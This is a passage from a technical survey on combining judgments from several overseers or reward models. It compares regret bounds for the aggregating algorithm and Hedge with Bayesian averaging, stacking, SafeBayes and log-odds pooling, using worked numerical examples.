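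With $N$ overseers and equal initial weights, the regret is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. Doubling the number of overseers raises this bound by only $(\ln 2)/\eta$, so including an overseer who may turn out to be useless weakens the guarantee only slightly. Giving more initial weight to the overseers the developer trusts tightens the bound for them and loosens it for the others. If A starts with half the weight and B and C with a quarter each, then with $\eta = 1$ the aggregator's total loss exceeds A's by at most 0.69 and B's or C's by at most 1.39. Reid and colleagues describe this term as the penalty for the initial guess about which overseer is best.

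### Which losses are mixable

A higher learning rate gives a smaller bound but makes the substitution step harder, so the best guarantee comes from the highest rate at which the step still works. *Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019) gives this rate for the two most common losses on probability forecasts. For log loss, the rate is 1 and the regret is at most $\ln N$. For square loss on forecasts and answers between 0 and 1, the rate is 2 and the regret is at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$. Under square loss, the aggregator can instead announce the plain weighted average if it lowers the rate to 1/2, but the bound then grows fourfold, to $2\ln N$.

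The rate also depends on the scale of the scores. For square loss on a range from $a$ to $b$, *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives a highest rate of $2/(b-a)^2$. If overseers grade answers from 0 to 10, the rate is 0.02 and the bound is $50 \ln N$ in squared points. Raw reward-model scores have no fixed range, so a developer has to clip or rescale them before this guarantee applies.

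Vovk also proved a converse, which Reid and colleagues cite, that only mixable losses allow a regret that stays below a constant. A related result in Vovk's *A game of prediction with expert advice* (1998) covers weaker guarantees as well. *AA for Packs*, a set of slides from Royal Holloway, states that if some method can always keep its loss below $A$ times any overseer's loss plus $B \ln N$, then the aggregating algorithm can do at least as well with a suitable learning rate. A developer who wants a better worst-case bound of this form has to change the loss or the benchmark, since another weighting scheme won't provide one.

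This worst-case bound can be close to what happens on real data, though such bounds often aren't. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, worked out the best learning rate for a version of square loss that covers events with several outcomes, then combined bookmakers' forecasts of football and tennis matches. They report that the bound was not excessively loose for football and was rather tight for tennis.

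The 0/1 loss, which counts mistakes, is not mixable. Suppose two overseers with equal weights disagree, one answering yes and the other no. One of them is wrong whatever the answer is, so the mixed loss is the same in both cases:

$$m = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{2}.$$

This is below 1/2 for every positive learning rate. An aggregator that answers yes has a loss of 1 if the correct answer is no, which is too much, and answering no has the same problem. Randomizing doesn't help. If the aggregator answers yes with probability $q$, its expected loss is $1-q$ when the correct answer is yes and $q$ when it is no. These add up to 1, so they can't both be below 1/2. Orabona proves the same for the absolute difference between forecast and correct answer, and shows that a randomized verdict's expected number of mistakes is half such a difference.

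Square loss avoids the problem because hedging gives a lower expected loss than guessing. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whichever answer is correct, while a coin flip between yes and no has an expected loss of 1/2.

### Bayesian averaging is the log-loss case

Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, step 4 multiplies an overseer's weight by $e^{\ln p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}$, which is just $p_k(y_t \mid x_t)$, the probability it gave to the right answer. That is Bayes' rule. The mixed loss becomes

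$$m_t(y) = -\ln \sum_k w_{t,k}\, p_k(y \mid x_t),$$

which is the log loss of the weighted average forecast. The substitution step asks for a forecast that does no worse than this, and the weighted average satisfies it with equality. Bayesian model averaging is therefore the aggregating algorithm for log loss. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* lists it as a special case alongside the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a method for yes/no predictions.

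The procedure that puts all its weight on one wrong model also has a guarantee that doesn't require any model to be right. On any data, the procedure's total log loss is at most $\ln N$ nats above that of the best of the $N$ models. For the panel of A, B and C, the limit is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats.

Both descriptions of the panel are accurate, because they compare the aggregator with different things. After 1,000 questions, the model built on A has a total log loss of about 500 nats, and the Bayesian mixture has at most 1.10 nats more, a negligible difference. But a forecaster who knew how often each pattern of verdicts was right would have a total of about 301 nats. The bound doesn't cover this gap of about 200 nats, because it compares the mixture only with single overseers on the list, and none of them could have achieved the lower loss.

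The bound also holds in the runs where the posterior settles on B, the less accurate overseer, because regret counts losses only on the questions that came up, and B's total loss on those questions is lower.

The proof gives the exact regret of the mixture as well. With equal initial weights and log loss, it is

$$R_T = \ln N - \ln \sum_k e^{-(L_T^{(k)} - \min_j L_T^{(j)})}.$$

If all three overseers are tied, the sum is 3 and the regret is zero. If one overseer leads both others by one correct answer, each of the others contributes 1/4 and the regret is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. With a lead of two answers, the regret is 0.98 nats. The regret approaches its maximum as the posterior concentrates on the leading overseer.

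The same formula shows that the mixture's regret can't be negative, so Bayesian averaging never has a lower total log loss than the overseer with the best record in hindsight, however well the overseers complement one another. In the regression experiment of Grünwald and van Ommen, a mixture beat the model closest to the truth. This is consistent with the formula because, with noisy data, some other model on a large list will usually have fitted the observed points better than that one did.

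If an overseer gives an answer zero probability and that answer comes up, the overseer has infinite log loss. Its weight drops to zero and stays there, even if it is right about everything afterward.

### Hedge and its bound

Many oversight decisions are yes or no, and the constant bound cannot be achieved for those. The standard alternative is Hedge, which keeps the exponential weights but replaces the substitution step with a random choice. The aggregator picks one overseer with probability equal to its weight and copies its verdict.

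The aggregator's expected loss in a round is then the weighted average of the overseers' losses. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, an inequality due to Hoeffding puts that average at most $\eta/8$ above the mixed loss. The mixed losses still telescope, so with equal initial weights

$$\mathbb{E}[L_T] \le L_T^{(i)} + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A high learning rate shrinks the first of the two extra terms and a low one shrinks the second. They balance at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives an expected regret of at most

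$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

The developer needs to know the number of questions in advance to set this rate. A developer who doesn't know it can lower the rate as the questions come in, but the bound is then somewhat larger.

| Loss and method | Bound on regret | With 10 overseers and 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Square loss, substituted forecast | ½ ln N | 1.15 |
| Log loss, Bayesian mixture | ln N | 2.30 |
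| Square loss, plain weighted average | 2 ln N | 4.61 |
| 0/1 loss, Hedge | √((T/2) ln N) | 107 |

Little of the large gap between 1.15 and 107 comes from looseness in the proof. Suppose two overseers always contradict each other and coin flips decide the correct answers. Any aggregator will then make 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 questions. The overseer who turns out better will make about 40 fewer on average, so no method can guarantee an expected regret below 40, while Hedge's bound for two overseers is 59.

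A developer also cannot get the smaller number by collecting forecasts under square loss and rounding them to yes or no. If the best overseer gives definite verdicts and makes 2,000 mistakes, the aggregator's total square loss is at most about 2,001. But a forecast on the wrong side of 1/2 may have a loss of only 1/4, so this bound allows up to about 8,000 wrong decisions.

A developer might also prefer a weighted vote to the lottery. *AA for Packs* explains that the aggregating algorithm still works for losses that aren't mixable if one relaxes the substitution step, letting the verdict's loss reach a multiple $C$ of the mixed loss. The bound then becomes $C$ times the overseer's loss plus $(C/\eta)\ln N$. For a weighted vote on yes/no questions, $C$ is always above 2. If the best of ten overseers makes 2,000 mistakes, the most favorable learning rate gives a bound of about 4,138. A weighted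 vote can't avoid the factor of two, because an opponent who knows the weights can make every vote wrong, while the better of two overseers who always contradict each other is wrong at most half the time. Randomizing protects the aggregator only if whoever sets the questions can't predict the draw.

### What a relative guarantee permits

If an overseer makes 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 questions, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most about 2,107. This bound applies to the average over the aggregator's own random draws, so the actual number can be higher. With 95% probability, the draws add no more than about 122 further mistakes.

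Whether 2,107 mistakes is acceptable depends on whether the best overseer's 2,000 was. If the best overseer is no better than a coin, the bound permits 5,107 mistakes, and Hedge still meets its guarantee. The three-overseer panel has a milder version of this problem. Over 1,000 questions, the bound allows Hedge about 23 more mistakes than the best overseer, or roughly 223 in all, while a plain majority vote makes about 114 if the overseers' mistakes are independent. But if one overseer is good and the other two share a blind spot, Hedge would move its weight to the good one, and the majority vote has no comparable protection.

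Regret compares the aggregator with B only on the answers the model actually gave. When a developer trains the model against the aggregator's verdicts, its later answers depend on those verdicts. Had the aggregator followed B from the start, the model would have learned to give different answers, and B might have judged them better or worse than the ones it saw. The bound still holds for the actual answers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the aggregator had followed B.

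### Overseers that abstain, and overseers that change

Some overseers are competent on only some of the questions; a chemist, for example, may be willing to judge only answers about chemistry. *Sleeping Experts*, another set of slides from Royal Holloway, describes a simple way to include such specialists. When an overseer abstains, the aggregator treats it as having given the aggregator's own verdict. Their losses in that round are then equal and cancel when the totals are compared. For a mixable loss, the aggregator's total loss on the questions that the chemist did judge is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$ above the chemist's, and the same holds for every other specialist on its own questions. This guarantee is stronger than closeness to the best overseer overall, and it suits panels in which nobody is best at everything.

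The ordinary weights adapt slowly when the best overseer changes over time. An overseer that has fallen far behind needs as long to catch up as it took to fall behind. In the panel, a lead of 50 correct answers gives A odds of $4^{50}$ to one over B, and B must then be right 50 more times than A before their weights are equal.

Fixed share solves this with one extra step. After each update, the aggregator takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the overseers:

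$$w_{t+1,k} = (1-\alpha)\, \tilde{w}_{t+1,k} + \frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $\tilde{w}_{t+1,k}$ is the weight after the usual update. With three overseers and $\alpha = 0.0003$, no weight falls below 0.0001. B can then overtake a dominant A after a lead of about seven correct answers, and even an overseer whose weight had dropped to zero can return.

The guarantee follows from the original bound. Imagine a separate adviser for every possible sequence of overseers, such as one that follows A for 4,000 questions and then B. Fixed share gives the same weights as the aggregating algorithm applied to all these imaginary advisers, with initial weights that favor sequences with few changes. For a sequence with $m$ changes, the regret is at most

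$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + m \ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T - m - 1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

With 10 overseers, 10,000 questions, square loss, three changes and $\alpha = 0.0003$, this bound is about 18. The corresponding bound against one fixed overseer is 1.15, but a sequence that switches at the right moments may have a far lower loss than any fixed overseer. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) also uses mixability to compete with a changing benchmark. Its method keeps one base learner for every round so far, so the computation per round grows.

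### Bayesians and regret minimizers in a market

The bounds above compare an aggregator with its own panel, whereas *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares learners with one another by letting them compete for wealth.

In their model, one of several states occurs in each round, with fixed probabilities that the investors may not know. Each investor divides all their wealth among assets, one for each state. An asset pays out only if its state occurs, and its price is the total wealth that investors have put into it. When a state occurs, each investor's wealth is multiplied by the fraction of it they had put into that state's asset, divided by the asset's price.

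An investor's allocation therefore works like a probability forecast under log loss. The logarithm of the ratio of two investors' wealth changes by exactly the difference between their total log losses. The market is a Bayesian mixture because prices are the average of the investors' forecasts weighted by wealth, and wealth shares change by Bayes' rule. Kalnishkan (2009) uses investment similarly to give an intuition for the aggregating algorithm.

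An investor survives if their share of the wealth doesn't shrink toward zero. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives exactly when their regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. They measure regret against the best fixed allocation in hindsight, not the best model on the investor's own list. A Bayesian investor can therefore stay within $\ln N$ nats of the best of the $N$ models on their list while their regret grows without limit.

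If the list is finite and includes the true probabilities, then on every sequence of states the Bayesian finishes at most $\ln(1/\lambda)$ nats behind an investor who knew those probabilities from the start, where $\lambda$ is the prior weight of the true model. The proof again uses the fact that a sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. The Bayesian's expected regret therefore stays below a constant, and the Bayesian drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing. This includes learners with regret of order $\ln T$, which is usually considered excellent. If two investors both have logarithmic regret, the one with the smaller constant in front of the logarithm drives out the other.

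The result reverses if the true probabilities are not on the list. The posterior settles on the closest model, so the Bayesian loses a fixed amount in each round, and any investor whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ eventually takes all the wealth.

In one simulation there were two states, with true probabilities of 70% and 30%. The closest model on the Bayesian's list said 80% and 20%, an error of 0.028 nats per round. The opponent used UCB, a rule that tries out options and favors those that could still prove best. Over a million rounds, the UCB learner's share of the wealth approached 100%. During the first 10,000, however, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time, because the UCB learner's experiments also lost it wealth. The UCB learner had the correct probabilities among its options, so this simulation doesn't show what happens when neither learner has them.

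A slightly wrong Bayesian lasts longer against a competitor whose regret grows faster. Easley and colleagues measure the Bayesian's error by $\epsilon$, the largest amount by which its closest model misjudges the probability of any event. They estimate a survival time of order $1/\epsilon^2$ against a competitor with constant regret and $1/\epsilon^4$ against one with a regret of $\sqrt{T}$. With an error of one percentage point, their equation gives about 25 million rounds against the $\sqrt{T}$ competitor. The Bayesian eventually loses, but many real decisions would be over by then.

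Errors in updating also matter. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian whose list includes the truth but who, in each round, gives slightly too much or too little weight to the new observation, with errors that average out to zero. They prove that its beliefs never settle and that its regret grows in proportion to $T$. This happens because the errors multiply. A factor of 1.01 followed by one of 0.99 gives slightly less than 1, so old evidence gradually loses weight. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, which may be very small when the errors are small. With errors of 1%, evidence typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight.

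Easley and colleagues also propose two repairs. The first adds $1/t^2$ to every weight after round $t$ and rescales, much like fixed share with a share that shrinks over time. Its regret stays constant if the probabilities never change and grows only logarithmically if they change a few times, as long as every set of probabilities is on the list.

The other repair handles the case where the true model isn't on the list. The investor follows the Bayesian forecast while running a no-regret method in the background, and switches to that method permanently if the forecast falls too far behind. This keeps the expected regret constant when the list contains the true model and roughly of order $\sqrt{T}$ when it doesn't. The threshold for switching has to be high to prevent false alarms, so the safeguard is slow. With the three models from the simulation, equal prior weights and a horizon of a million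 rounds, a Bayesian forecast losing 0.028 nats per round would trigger the switch only after about 560,000 rounds.

### The price of not assuming realizability

The investors in these results often use the same update rule. Easley and colleagues point out that the standard exponential-weights algorithm for this problem is itself Bayesian updating with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities. The investors differ mainly in what they rule out in advance. The Bayesian who wins considers only a short list of possibilities, which happens to include the truth.

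This lets us quantify the benefit of realizability. With two states and fixed probabilities, a learner that rules nothing out has a regret of about $\frac{1}{2}\ln T$, or 4.6 nats after 10,000 rounds and 6.9 after a million. A Bayesian with a short list of models that includes the true one avoids this growing regret. But if the list omits the true model and the closest model on it is the one in the simulation, the Bayesian loses about 282 nats in 10,000 rounds and 28,000 in a million.

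In the market, even 4.6 nats is serious because wealth compounds, and the cautious learner ends up with roughly a hundredth of the Bayesian's wealth, up to a constant factor. An aggregator of overseers has no such competitor, and its losses add up instead of compounding. Spread over 10,000 questions, 4.6 nats is less than 0.0005 nats per question. For a developer who does learn the right answers, this extra loss is small compared with the damage from a wrong list.

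The regret bound grows by about $\frac{1}{2}\ln T$ for each free parameter the aggregator has to learn. Competing with the best fixed weighting of ten overseers requires learning nine weights, since the tenth follows from the rest. Over 10,000 questions under log loss, the bound is about 41 nats, compared with 2.3 for competing with the best single overseer.

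## Doing better than the best single overseer

Bayesian model averaging and regret-minimizing aggregation both aim at the best single overseer. The posterior weights settle on the closest model, and the regret bounds compare the aggregator only with individual members of the panel. An aggregator that should beat every overseer needs a harder benchmark, the smallest total loss that any fixed weighting of the panel could have achieved:

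$$L_T^{\text{mix}} = \min_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_{t,k},\; y_t\Big),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Giving all the weight to one overseer is also a weighting, so this loss is never higher than that of the best single overseer.

For the panel of A, B and C, suppose the analyst again treats each overseer as 80% reliable and simply averages the three forecasts.

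| Overseers who are right | Share of questions | Pool's probability for the right answer | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 49.3% | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Two | 39.3% | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| One | 10.4% | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| None | 0.9% | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Average | | | 0.422 |

The equal-weight pool has a loss of about 0.42 nats per question, compared with 0.50 for model A. The best fixed weights, about 39%, 33% and 28%, lower that loss by less than 0.001 nats. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from averaging rather than from tuning the weights, which fits the finding that learned weights rarely beat a plain mean of reward models.

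### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts answers that the models have not seen. Statisticians had mostly used it for point forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, extended it to whole probability distributions. Under log loss, their weights maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

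where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$ and $M_k$ is model $k$. Because the sum over models is inside the logarithm, a model can earn weight by doing well where the others do badly, even if its own average loss is mediocre.

Leaving out observation $i$ prevents a flexible model from getting credit for memorizing it. Doing this exactly requires refitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight draws from its posterior to approximate the refits. They smooth the largest of these weights, which would otherwise make the estimate unstable, and use a diagnostic to identify observations that still need an actual refit. In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician Merlise Clyde notes that no data splitting is necessary when the forecasts don't depend on the data used to learn the weights for combining them. This applies to a developer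 whose overseers are already fixed.

Stacking is much more likely than Bayesian averaging to keep following the panel's majority vote. After 1,000 questions, by a normal approximation, no overseer has more than half of the stacking weight in about 98% of runs, so the aggregator still follows the majority. By then, Bayesian averaging has stopped following it in about 97% of runs. Stacking needs a reasonable amount of data, however, because after only 200 questions one overseer has more than half the weight in roughly 30% of runs.

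Yao and colleagues compared the two methods in several simulations. In the simplest, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the candidate with mean 3, whose expected log score is 0.08 nats per observation below that of the true distribution. A mixture with 60% of the weight on mean 3 and 40% on mean 4 is only about 0.01 nats below. Stacking produced mixtures like this and had a better log score than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples.

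They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy had its own prior weight, so Bayesian averaging shifted toward that candidate and produced worse forecasts. Stacking hardly changed, because a copy makes no new combined forecast possible. This matters for a panel with several AI judges built on the same underlying model, because Bayesian averaging would give that group more influence simply for having more members.

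Another simulation used 15 regression models, each containing a different one of the 15 variables that affected the outcome. Stacking beat six other methods, including Bayesian averaging, at sample sizes from 5 to 200. When the candidates instead included the true model, stacking was unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

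Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) proved in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that, for a class of Bayesian linear regressions, the loss with stacking weights divided by the loss with the best possible weights approaches one as the sample grows. The result applies to stacking point predictions and doesn't require the true model to be among those being combined.

### When Bayesian averaging still wins

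Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, varied how far the truth lay from the list of candidate models. In the opening example, the list had three regression models, each with three variables that the others lacked. The sample size was 100, and the risk was the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

| True model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Most probable single model |
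|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Uses variables from all three models | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Uses variables from two models, plus one on no list | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Uses variables from one model, plus two on no list | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian averaging did better than stacking when the true model was among the candidates, and slightly better in the last case. Clarke attributes the last result to the two missing variables acting like extra noise around the first model, since averaging handles noise well. Stacking did better when the truth combined parts of several candidates, as it does in a panel whose members catch different mistakes.

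However, Bayesian averaging did much worse than stacking in large samples even in the simulation by Yao and colleagues that included the true model. They attribute this to the priors on the models' internal parameters. Widening a nearly flat prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes a model's predictions but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. Overseers with fixed forecasts have no internal parameters, so this problem doesn't affect them.

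Stacking can fail when averaging does. Clyde keeps the eight normal candidates but moves the true mean to 42. Averaging then selects the candidate with mean 8, and stacking can do no better. Yao and colleagues agree that stacking can never beat the best linear combination of the candidates. In the panel, no average of the forecasts can exceed 80%, so even the best weighting loses 0.42 nats per question, compared with 0.30 for the true process.

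### A prior on combinations

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, used ten decision trees to test Minka's proposal of a prior on weightings of the models. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which produced $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ weightings, and started with equal prior probability on each. If a weighting classified $r$ of $n$ training examples correctly, its likelihood was

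$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-r},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an assumed error rate. The final forecast averaged over all the weightings by posterior probability.

| Method | Average accuracy on 50 datasets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging (equal votes of trees trained on resampled data) | 82.79% |
| Boosting (later trees concentrate on earlier mistakes) | 83.62% |
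| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |

The ranking supports Minka, but two datasets account for about 70% of Bayesian averaging's mean deficit against bagging. On one of them, Bayesian averaging scored 31% and bagging scored 60%. Bayesian combination's lead over boosting was also far too small to be statistically significant.

As data accumulate, the posterior over weightings also concentrates, but on a good combination of overseers. In the panel, every weighting that gives no overseer more than half the weight produces the majority vote. The vote is right on 8.6% more of the questions than A is, so after about 110 questions there is a 99% chance that it is ahead of A. Telling A and B apart with the same confidence takes about 17,600 questions. A developer can therefore learn that voting helps from far less data than it takes to learn which overseer is best.

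### Tempered posteriors and SafeBayes

Another repair keeps the original list of models and slows down the learning. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$w_{t,k}^{(\eta)} \propto \pi_k \prod_{s<t} p_k(y_s \mid x_s)^{\eta}.$$

Under log loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate in the aggregating algorithm's weight update. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting $\eta = 0$ keeps the weights at their prior values.

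Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, recount an argument for why a small enough $\eta$ helps. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution and $\tilde p$ the closest model on the list. Replace each model $p_k$ with

$$p^*(x,y)\left[\frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{\tilde p(y \mid x)}\right]^{\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough that none of these functions sums to more than one, they can serve as a new list of models. The new list contains the truth, because the bracket equals one for the closest model. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the new list gives exactly the tempered weights on the old one, because every model shares the factor $p^*$, which cancels.

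For A and B, the condition holds when $\eta$ is below about 0.044. An extra correct answer then multiplies the odds by only 1.06 instead of 4. With equal priors, the chance that B's weight ever reaches 99 times A's is at most about 1%. Under ordinary updating, B had over 99% of their combined weight in roughly a fifth of runs after 1,000 questions.

Nobody can calculate the right $\eta$ without knowing the truth, so the SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen estimates it from the data. In its main version, it picks the $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes

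$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_k w_{t,k}^{(\eta)} \left[-\ln p_k(y_t \mid x_t)\right].$$

This is the expected log loss from drawing one model at random from the current posterior and using it alone. Ordinary Bayesian forecasting averages the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm, which can make the loss much smaller.

This difference repairs the regression failure. In that failure, a mixture of individually bad models had a low log loss, but a model drawn at random from the mixture has a high loss. SafeBayes therefore lowers $\eta$ until the weights move to models that are good on their own. In one version of the experiment, with polynomials and 100 data points, it chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

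However, SafeBayes still targets the best single model, because its criterion averages the models' individual losses and gives a model no credit for improving the pooled forecast. With equal weights on A, B and C, the criterion is 0.514 nats per question, although the pooled forecast loses only 0.422.

SafeBayes can also leave the posterior too narrow. Wu and Martin checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the target value. In a simple example where the model assumed the wrong variance, coverage under SafeBayes fell further below 95% as the misspecification grew, while a bootstrap method designed for coverage stayed close to 95%. In a more severely misspecified logistic regression, none of the four methods they tried for choosing $\eta$ corrected the coverage. They did not test predictions, which SafeBayes was mainly meant to improve.

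### The dispute over log-loss stacking

Stacking under log loss can still have the problem that SafeBayes was designed to avoid. Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, tried it on a regression problem in which about half the points were noise-free and the correct curve was a flat line. With 50 data points and polynomials of degree up to 30, Bayesian averaging produced a wildly bending curve, stacking produced one that bent less, and SafeBayes produced a nearly flat one. Stacking caught up with SafeBayes at around 80 points, and Bayesian averaging caught up at around 120.

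Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because a mixture of individually bad models can also have low log loss on held-out points. Grünwald and de Heide accept that log-loss stacking is the right tool when the goal is to minimize log loss itself, as in data compression. They object that people usually choose log loss for its general mathematical properties and then use the forecasts for something else.

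They acknowledge that the comparison may have been biased, because the stacking software was unstable in many of their small samples and they kept generating datasets until its diagnostics looked acceptable. But choosing a single model by leave-one-out log loss gave very similar results, which makes it less likely that the software caused the problem.

Yao and colleagues reply in their rejoinder that stacking works with any scoring rule and that the choice should depend on the application. Some evidence suggests this would help. In a related regression with known noise variance, Grünwald and van Ommen found that cross-validation with squared error behaved much like SafeBayes, while cross-validation with log loss did not work. The reply is enough for a developer who knows how the verdicts will be used and can stack directly on the loss from wrong approvals and rejections. It is less useful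 if several teams will use the same scores for purposes nobody has specified yet.

Stacking also assumes that future questions resemble past ones. If the mix of questions changes in a known way, Yao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the kinds of past questions that will become more common. This is difficult when the change comes from training a model against the panel, because the developer may not know in advance what kinds of answers the model will start to give.

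### Competing with mixtures online

Online methods can compete with the best weighting without assuming that the future resembles the past. They do this by treating every possible weighting as an adviser and running the aggregating algorithm on all of them. Under log loss, this is Minka's proposal with a prior spread over the continuous range of weightings.

In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden trace this approach to Cover's 1991 work on investment, where the weights are shares of a portfolio. Vovk and Watkins later showed that regret against the best fixed weighting of experts' forecasts under log loss grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, $T$. Standard optimization methods guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for bounded convex losses.

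With three overseers there are two free weights, so the regret over 1,000 questions is about 7 nats, plus a constant. The best weighting's total loss is about 79 nats below A's, a gain much larger than the regret, so the harder benchmark is worth using. If the three overseers made identical mistakes, there would be no gain, because no weighting would beat A. The computation also gets harder as the panel grows. A grid as coarse as the one Monteith and colleagues used has 59,049 weightings for ten overseers and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

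### Pooling log odds

A linear average can dilute strong evidence. If one overseer gives an answer a 0.1% chance of being right and another gives it 50%, their linear average is about 25%. That is far too high if the first overseer's probabilities are trustworthy, because the second has offered no evidence either way.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the forecasts instead:

$$p(j) = c \prod_k p_k(j)^{w_k},$$

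where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a yes/no question, this means averaging the log odds. With equal weights, the pooled probability in the example is about 3%.

The same property makes the weights dangerous to learn. Neyman and Roughgarden give a case with two experts in which no method can keep regret low against an unrestricted opponent. The aggregator must set its weights before seeing the forecasts, so one expert starts with at least half the weight. In the first round, the opponent has that expert give the true outcome a probability of $e^{-T}$, while the other gives it 1/2. The pool loses about $T/2$ nats. The other expert is perfect from then on, so the aggregator can never make up the loss.

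They rule this out by requiring every expert to be calibrated, so that, for example, outcomes an expert gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. An expert can then give tiny probabilities only to outcomes that are correspondingly rare. The opponent can still correlate the experts' forecasts in almost any way. Under this condition, adjusting the weights by small gradient steps gives expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ against the best fixed weights.

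Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee still holds when experts are only approximately calibrated, as long as no expert's probability is too low by more than a fixed factor. The panel easily meets this condition, since model B puts the chance that B is wrong at 20% when it is really 21%. The condition fails for an overseer that is sometimes certain and wrong.

An equal-weight logarithmic pool of the panel loses 0.416 nats per question, only slightly less than the linear average. Its weights sum to one, so it assigns only 80% to an answer even when the panel is unanimous. If the analyst adds the log odds instead of averaging them, a unanimous answer gets 98%, and the loss falls to 0.302 nats, almost as low as that of the true process.

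Adding log odds works here because the overseers make their mistakes independently. If B and C copied A, the same rule would lose 0.85 nats per question, more than the 0.69 lost by always predicting 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee covers only weights that sum to one.

### Predicting outside the model class

Mixing models can help even when the benchmark is still the best single model. Suppose a developer fits a logistic regression that turns the overseers' scores into a probability that an answer is good. A proper method always forecasts with one setting of the regression's parameters, while an improper method may also use mixtures of several settings, which usually don't match any single setting.

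*On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) shows that restricting a learner to proper methods can increase its regret. Let $\gamma$ be the farthest the truth may lie from the model class, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. For a broad set of problems, every proper method has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{\gamma n}$ after $n$ examples. Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which mixes over all parameter settings, keeps regret to order $d \log n$ whatever process generates the data, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

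For logistic regression, the lower bound on a proper method's average excess loss is proportional to

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\gamma S}{n}},\; \frac{e^{2S/5}}{n}\right\},$$

where $S$ is the largest log odds that the model can express. If $S$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 1%, the slower square-root rate applies until about 30,000 examples. Linear regression with squared error is much less sensitive, because the loss is equally curved everywhere and so always carries information about the best parameters.

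The full algorithm takes a lot of computation, so Marsden and colleagues tested a substitute that needs less. They fitted the model to random subsets of the data and averaged the forecasts, weighting each by how well its model fit. One task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with some typed digits mixed in that the model had not been designed for. As the share of typed digits rose from zero to 20%, the best single fit got worse, while the averaged forecasts stayed stable.

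Mixing of this kind avoids the penalty for committing to one model too early, but it doesn't solve the panel's problem because it doesn't search for the best mixture. Marsden and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the aggregating algorithm's forecasts converge to those of the best-fitting single model. They also give an example in which that model has no predictive power while a mixture of two models has zero loss.

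### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in what they compete with. All of those in the table need right answers to learn from.

| Method | Benchmark | Assumption about the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Best fixed linear weighting | Future questions resemble past ones | One optimization, plus refits or an approximation if the models learn from the same data |
| Bayes' rule on weightings, under log loss | Best fixed linear weighting | None | The number of weightings grows exponentially with the panel |
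| SafeBayes | Best single model | Independent draws from a fixed process | Recomputing the posterior for many values of η |
| Online logarithmic pooling | Best fixed logarithmic weighting | Overseers are at least roughly calibrated | Little computation, but regret of order √T log T |
| Aggregating algorithm over a model class | Best single model in the class | None, for mixable losses | Averaging over all parameter settings |

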